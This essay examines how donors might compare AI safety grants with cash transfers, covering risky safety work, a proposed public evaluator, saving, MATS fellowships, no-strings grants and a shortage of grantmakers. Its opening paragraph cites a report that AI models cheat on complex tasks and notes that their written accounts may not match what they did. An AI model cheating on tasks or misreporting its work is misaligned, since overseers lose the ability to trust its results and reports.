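*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is strong evidence of progress if the testers checked what the models did, but weaker evidence if they relied on what the models wrote. Even if cheating has fallen, it is hard to credit a particular grant, because the companies train the models and many groups study cheating.

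### Work that may do harm

Cash transfers can hurt people, but a trial with a control group would show whether they do so on average, and they generally don't. AI safety work, however, could make a catastrophe more likely without anyone finding out.

One way safety work can increase risk is by speeding up AI development. A technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, which brings in customers and investment. Suppose such a project removes two microdooms of risk directly but adds one to three by leading to more powerful systems sooner. Its net effect could be anywhere from removing one microdoom to adding one. In the Center for AI Safety's models, it would count for the same number of research years either way.

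NunoSempere worries mainly that warnings about powerful AI attract people who want to build it, and suggests three responses. Funders could stick to work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems), though this work could still draw attention to AI. They could accept some risk of harm and lower their estimates accordingly. Or they could decide that everyone has now heard about AI, so more safety work can't add much to the damage already done. The last argument is persuasive about publicity, but it doesn't cover techniques that make AI more profitable.

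Policy work can backfire in other ways. Larsen noted that a badly written law might create a licensing body that the industry soon controls, and that such a law could raise the risk by five percentage points instead of lowering it by one. The campaign would then do harm on average if the chance of such a law were more than one in six. Few people could say with confidence whether that chance is one in three or one in twenty.

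Abramovitch's formula allows for harm, because the score for alignment can be negative. But the evaluator's opinions determine that score, so it is not evidence that those opinions are right. A video calling for a pause in AI development might get 200 adjusted minutes per dollar from a donor who wants a pause and −200 from one who thinks a pause would be a disaster.

A cash benchmark is least useful when it is unclear whether a grant would do good or harm. Suppose a grant might be worth 100 times as much as cash, or −100 times as much. Those values average to zero, but that doesn't make the grant about as good as cash, and a donor who wants to avoid doing harm has good reason to prefer cash.

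### The argument over a public evaluator

Both sides of the debate that Trazzi started in September 2025 accept most of these problems. They disagree about whether rough public estimates would still improve donors' decisions.

Those in favour argue that donors already make these comparisons whenever they choose one grant over another, and that writing the numbers down exposes the reasoning. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (Nottingham, 2025) shows how little information donors have otherwise. After about 20 hours of work, Nottingham had found 13 non-profits trying to make very advanced AI safe. Six were publicly seeking donations, and Nottingham was unsure how to rank them. Often the only information about a project on Manifund was its own appeal for money and, sometimes, the fact that other funders had not supported it.

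Longview Philanthropy uses such estimates to advise donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, but outsiders can't check whether the estimates lead to better grants. Austin Chen of Manifund thinks Longview and Open Philanthropy have little reason to publish their analyses, because they will get their funding either way and publishing exposes them to criticism. He also says that AI safety is a tight-knit field, and that it takes a thick skin to criticise people in it publicly.

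The sceptics' best argument is that an estimate of the results could be out of date before many donors had read it. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, pointed out that one study behind GiveWell's work took eight years from start to publication. ChatGPT was less than three years old at the time. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. Zabel also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would act on an estimate.

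In the earlier discussion that Eevee started, a commenter called Jason said that charity evaluators work well when charities have a track record, their programmes stay much the same for years, the field moves slowly, and the best groups need money they wouldn't otherwise get. GiveDirectly meets all four conditions, while most AI safety groups fail at least two.

Others objected that feedback does exist, though it is slow. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, can test long before any pandemic how well a system picks out known viruses in genetic data. A critic replied that such tests don't show how likely the next catastrophe is to come from a known virus, or how much early warning would help. Both points seem right, since a funder can use the tests to pick the better of two detection systems, but not to decide between funding detection and funding AI safety.

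Publishing estimates with invented inputs has a better record than sceptics suggest, because readers have corrected some of those inputs. Michael Dickens offered Trazzi a rough model that included the cost of building AnimalHarmBench, a test related to how AI systems treat animals. Someone who knew the project replied the same day that it had cost about a tenth of what Dickens assumed. The correction to The Inside View's viewing time was similarly large. Both errors might have survived in a private spreadsheet. Readers could correct them because somebody knew the true figures, but nobody knows how much a year of research reduces the risk, so publishing a guess about that will attract other guesses.

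Neel Nanda, another participant, thought any evaluator that ignored the deep disagreements was doomed, but he saw some promise in conditional estimates, which would give the effect of an extra $1 million for a project under a stated set of assumptions. This is probably the most useful form for a public estimate, because donors can ignore the result if they reject the assumptions and check the rest of the working if they accept them.

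The shortage of evaluators may matter as much as any of these arguments. A writer known as Larks reviewed AI safety organisations every year until 2021, and later described the reviews as a huge amount of somewhat painful work that helped an unknown number of people. Abramovitch planned to extend the video comparison to podcasts and books, and eventually to research and policy, but in April 2026 Chen said that Manifund was not preparing any further analyses.

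## Which option could serve as the default for AI safety money

A development funder who trusts none of the estimates can default to cash transfers. In *What's the GiveDirectly of longtermism & existential risk?*, Young (2021) asked on an online forum whether donors who want to protect the long-term future have a similar option. Young wanted an organisation of last resort with simple processes, room for very large sums, and benefits that most people could see.

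Many of the answers did not involve AI. One was a global network to screen wastewater for unknown pathogens. It could use a few billion dollars, but the person who suggested it knew of no organisation that needed the money. Another quoted the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had likened work on climate change to GiveDirectly as a fairly safe option. Larks, the former reviewer of AI safety organisations, disagreed, arguing that cash does a little good in most circumstances, while the case for climate work depends on unlikely extremes of warming. Larks added that some climate policies, such as a ban on air travel, would do far more harm than good.

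### Paying to slow AI down

Two of the answers were about AI, and both relied mainly on slowing it down. Linch suggested buying and closing mines that produce metals essential to AI chips. Linch called the idea "probably dumb" but thought it could absorb almost any amount of money.

Closing the mines probably wouldn't slow AI much. If a chip that sells for $30,000 contains $50 of a metal, a tenfold rise in the metal's price adds only 1.5% to the cost of the chip. Chipmakers would pay that, and the higher price would encourage other companies to open new mines. Everyone else who uses the metal would pay more too. If the metal were a bottleneck, governments that consider chips vital to their security would be unlikely to let the mines close.

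Another forum user, Thomas Kwa, suggested paying AI researchers to do slightly useful safety research, or nothing at all, instead of making AI more capable. Kwa thought this could use tens of billions of dollars a year before the funder had to start buying whole companies. But employers can hire replacements, and the offer would give more people a reason to become AI researchers. Muehlhauser (2026) also says in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two. If they are right, paying human researchers to stop will soon achieve very little.

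### Saving the money

Larks thought saving the money was the obvious equivalent of giving to GiveDirectly. Saving lets people in the future decide how to use the money, much as GiveDirectly lets people alive now decide. Larks didn't think either was a great option.

Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes a fund that invests donations to spend later, with the aim of protecting the long-term future. The fund started with $1 million and will become independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it holds at least $10 million by then.

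A savings fund can take any amount at little cost. But it does nothing about AI risk until somebody spends the money, so it only postpones the question of what to fund. Young, who proposed the fund, admitted that it "kicks the can down the road". Young also thought that, like cash, it lets the people who are suffering make their own decisions, but this seems wrong because a committee manages the fund.

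Waiting also has a particular drawback in AI safety, because the money may come too late to help. Suppose $1 million grows by 5% a year after inflation, to $1.63 million in ten years. If reducing risk costs the same then as now, saving beats spending only if the chance that the money comes too late is below 39%. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, expected the best opportunities to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. After that, Cotra thought, the field might have so much money that each dollar would matter less. A donor who expects transformative AI within five years should therefore be reluctant to save.

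### A fund or a fellowship

NunoSempere at first wanted to use the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark, but dropped it for several reasons. The fund spends little time on each grant, its returns fall fairly steeply as it grows, and its value varies from year to year depending on whether that year's bets succeed. Much of its money also goes to technical AI safety research, which a donor can assess directly. NunoSempere also doubted the fund's track record and its emphasis on technical work, but called these views idiosyncratic.

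The Long-Term Future Fund would be an unsteady default because its bar for grants has shifted. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, according to Bergal (2023), who chaired the fund. Donors were also giving less to long-term projects, so the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022. Because it was unsure how much money it would have, it also took a temporary measure that affected roughly the weakest 40% of the grants above its bar (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). An unchanged project that narrowly cleared the bar in early 2022 could have fallen below it a year later.

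NunoSempere was more willing to use technical research fellowships such as MATS as the default. They can grow somewhat and seem unlikely to increase risk. MATS selects its fellows carefully and gives them strong mentors, so it is probably at least as cost-effective as the AI safety community on average. A donor can therefore start by guessing what the whole community has achieved, which NunoSempere finds easier than guessing the tiny chance that one researcher prevents a catastrophe.

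This is only a partial endorsement. NunoSempere would let donors adjust the standard to their own preferences, and warns that if a billionaire funded all the plausible technical research, it would no longer work as a default. The range for its cost, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, is also too wide to settle most comparisons. It may be more useful to ask whether a proposal looks better than a few more MATS fellows, which a grantmaker can at least picture. (The fund and the fellowship also overlap. A list of grants by Bergal (2023), in *April 2023*, includes $316,000 for MATS in June 2022.)

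MATS would struggle to use very large sums. At the maximum computing budget per fellow, $100 million would cover stipends and computing for about 1,600 fellows. That is two and a half times the number of its alumni, and more than the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time in the field in 2025. If each mentor took four fellows, MATS would need to recruit 400 mentors from among people who are already busy.

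### When the default gets worse as it grows

Suppose a fellowship receives $10 million a year, and the last dollar reduces risk at a price of $100 million per basis point. If the last dollar does half as much good each time the budget doubles, the price per basis point doubles each time too.

| Fellowship's annual budget | Price per basis point for the last dollar | Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark | Does a project at $300 million per basis point beat it? |
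|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | 240x | No |
| $20 million | $200 million | 120x | No |
| $40 million | $400 million | 60x | Yes |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 24x | Yes |

The rival project is the same in every row, but it is worse than the fellowship when the fellowship has $20 million and better when the fellowship has $40 million. Using cash transfers as the benchmark largely avoids having the ranking depend on how much money the benchmark already has.

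How much the default's price per basis point rises with its budget depends on how steeply returns fall. Open Philanthropy's model of GiveWell's opportunities used a gentler curve, with the value of the last dollar falling by 23% each time spending doubles. On that curve, raising the fellowship's budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise its price only to about $237 million per basis point, and the rival project would still be less cost-effective. Nobody has measured the curve for AI safety fellowships. A funder who uses a fellowship as a default should at least specify its size, for example by asking whether a proposal is better than the next $5 million for MATS at its current budget.

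### No-strings grants to researchers

The closest equivalent to a cash transfer would be an unconditional grant to a researcher. *Alignment Fellowship*, a proposal from a prospective donor, would support about three people for two years each to work on whatever they thought best. The donor argued that applying for grants distracts researchers and pushes them towards work that is easy to explain to funders.

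A commenter described giving about $12,000 to a mathematics PhD, probably for a year of learning the field. The recipient discovered "glitch tokens", pieces of text that make language models behave strangely, and the result was for a while the third most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. This is encouraging, but the commenter chose which grant to describe, and upvotes measure researchers' interest rather than whether the work made AI safer.

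The same commenter thought $75,000 a year would achieve most of what a larger grant could. A 12-week place at MATS costs up to about $62,000 in stipend and computing alone, enough to support a researcher for ten months at $75,000 a year. A funder could fairly ask whether the mentors, colleagues and computing at MATS are worth more than those ten months, just as Blattman and Niehaus asked whether a cow was worth more than its cost in cash.

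Unconditional research grants are harder to use as a default than cash transfers, though, because the funder has to choose recipients well. GiveDirectly can pay every household in a poor village because nearly any poor family benefits from more money, but most people would produce no useful safety research if a donor paid their salary. A funder who removes the conditions has to judge the person instead of the plan. A cash transfer has also achieved its goal if a family spends it on itself, whereas a grant that supports a researcher who discovers nothing has not reduced any risk.

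The donor suggested letting members of the Alignment Forum vote on who should get the money, with anyone in the world eligible. Commenters expected a popularity contest that people would learn to game. One proposed a secret committee of about ten nominators. Another proposed a rating system in which a person's opinion counts for more if trusted people rate that person's judgement highly. Either might work for three grants, because people in a small field know each other's work. But $1 billion would pay more than 13,000 researchers $75,000 each for a year, and the voters would never have heard of most of them.

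Smaller grants would require even more selection. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker who prefers to fund people already seen doing good work and has at least a short call with most of them. Most of the grants are under $50,000. Even at $50,000 each, spending $1 billion would take 20,000 grants.

The table compares these options with cash.

| Option | Absorbs large sums? | Stable returns? | Measured effect? | Low overhead? | Unlikely to harm? |
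|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saving | Yes | Depends on later grants | No | Yes | Yes, but may come too late |
| Buying chip inputs | Yes | Doubtful | No | Unclear | No |
| Paying AI researchers to stop | Yes | Doubtful | No | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| MATS | Up to a point | No | Careers only | No, mentoring is costly | Probably |
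| No-strings research grants | No | No | No | Yes, apart from selection | Probably |

### The value of the last dollar

Open Philanthropy tried to set its default by considering how much good its last dollar would do. If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation ever spends should do the least good. A dollar granted today leaves one less for the end, so the foundation should make every grant that does more good per dollar than its last dollar would, and save the rest of its money. If it expects its last dollar to reduce risk at a cost of $500 million per basis point, it should fund a project that costs $300 million per basis point and turn down one that costs $800 million, even if it has plenty of money left that year.

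Open Philanthropy originally used cash transfers as a lower bound for the value of its last dollar. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) tentatively argued for a higher value. He imagined four ways that Open Philanthropy might later find billions of dollars' worth of grants five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, such as a growing need for AI safety work or a change of view about animals. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The last dollar would then be worth at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a dollar given to those charities, even if it achieved nothing in every other case.

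The 10% figures were only illustrations, and Karnofsky admitted that the new approach was of very limited use for deciding on particular grants. Cash had often given staff a fairly concrete standard, but the value of the last dollar depended on deep uncertainties about the future, which also affected the value of the grants they wanted to compare with it.

Cotra later tried to estimate the value of the last dollar spent on long-term work. Open Philanthropy wanted a single programme that could absorb billions of dollars at roughly constant returns, which Cotra called the "GiveDirectly of longtermism". AI safety was unsuitable because the field was small and consisted mostly of thinking, which costs little. Cotra chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens, including vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, faster detection, and stockpiles. The aim was to cut the time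 between finding a new virus and starting to distribute a vaccine or drug from several months or more to a few weeks.

The estimate assumed that the world would eventually develop this technology, and that the money would bring it forward by several months or a year. The benefit was the reduction in existential risk from pandemics during that time. If that risk is one basis point a year and the technology halves it, having the technology a year earlier removes half a basis point of risk.

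NunoSempere took the figure of $20 billion per basis point, or $200 trillion per world saved, from the interview with Cotra and treated it as a threshold for beating global development. In the interview, however, the figure is an estimate of what the pandemic programme would cost per basis point of risk removed. Cotra described it as conservative and thought AI safety was more cost-effective at the time.

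For a donor who counts only people alive today, the "GiveDirectly of longtermism" does less good at that price than GiveDirectly, unless the benefits of stopping ordinary pandemics make up the difference.

The figure helped Open Philanthropy judge whether it could spend a very large long-term budget on anything reasonable. It is much less useful for ranking AI safety projects, because nearly all the published cost estimates for those projects are lower. A funder who used it as the default would accept a project at $1 billion per basis point without learning that another was available at $10 million. At the time of the interview, Cotra was starting a second estimate, which would focus on AI and assume the money was spread over about ten interventions. That estimate would be a better guide because it would describe what the money would probably buy instead of the least it could buy.

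### Too few grantmakers

In 2021, Cotra saw a shortage of good things to fund as a major bottleneck. By 2026, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was finding more of them than its staff could handle, and it says staff time is now its main constraint. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

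Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new AI grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually stay in an account for another year. Saving is therefore already the default in practice, although Coefficient Giving would rather spend the money.

The shortage may get worse. 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient Giving funds, cites a forecast in its career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. According to the forecast, Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once Anthropic and OpenAI are public. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be about $2 billion to $5 billion a year.

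Coefficient Giving has started making larger grants and checking them less. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. This approach increases the amount each grantmaker gives out, but it also makes each mistake more expensive.

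Some people doubt that grantmakers are in short supply. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, the writer Scott Alexander named five organisations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might still have a funding gap because it wanted a wider range of donors, because the extra money would fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because staff had no time to look at it again. Only the last reason would reflect a shortage of grantmakers. Another commenter calculated that there were only about 28 full-time AI safety workers for each grantmaker, which didn't seem like many to oversee. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that much of the work is finding founders and helping them start new organisations, which a count of current workers leaves out.

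The grantmaker's answer is plausible, but Alexander's question still matters. A good default should be easy to fund when nobody has time to investigate, and topping up organisations with a good record nearly meets that standard. Alexander's five organisations would take $50 million between them, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. After that, someone would have to check whether they could use more. GiveDirectly also needs staff to expand, but those staff can follow much the same procedure in each new village and don't have to assess research plans.

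Funding more places at MATS or a similar fellowship is probably the best default now for a donor with up to a few million dollars. A funder with $1 billion a year would soon run out of good applicants and mentors, so its realistic default is to save whatever it can't spend well. The sooner it expects advanced AI, the lower its bar for spending now should be.
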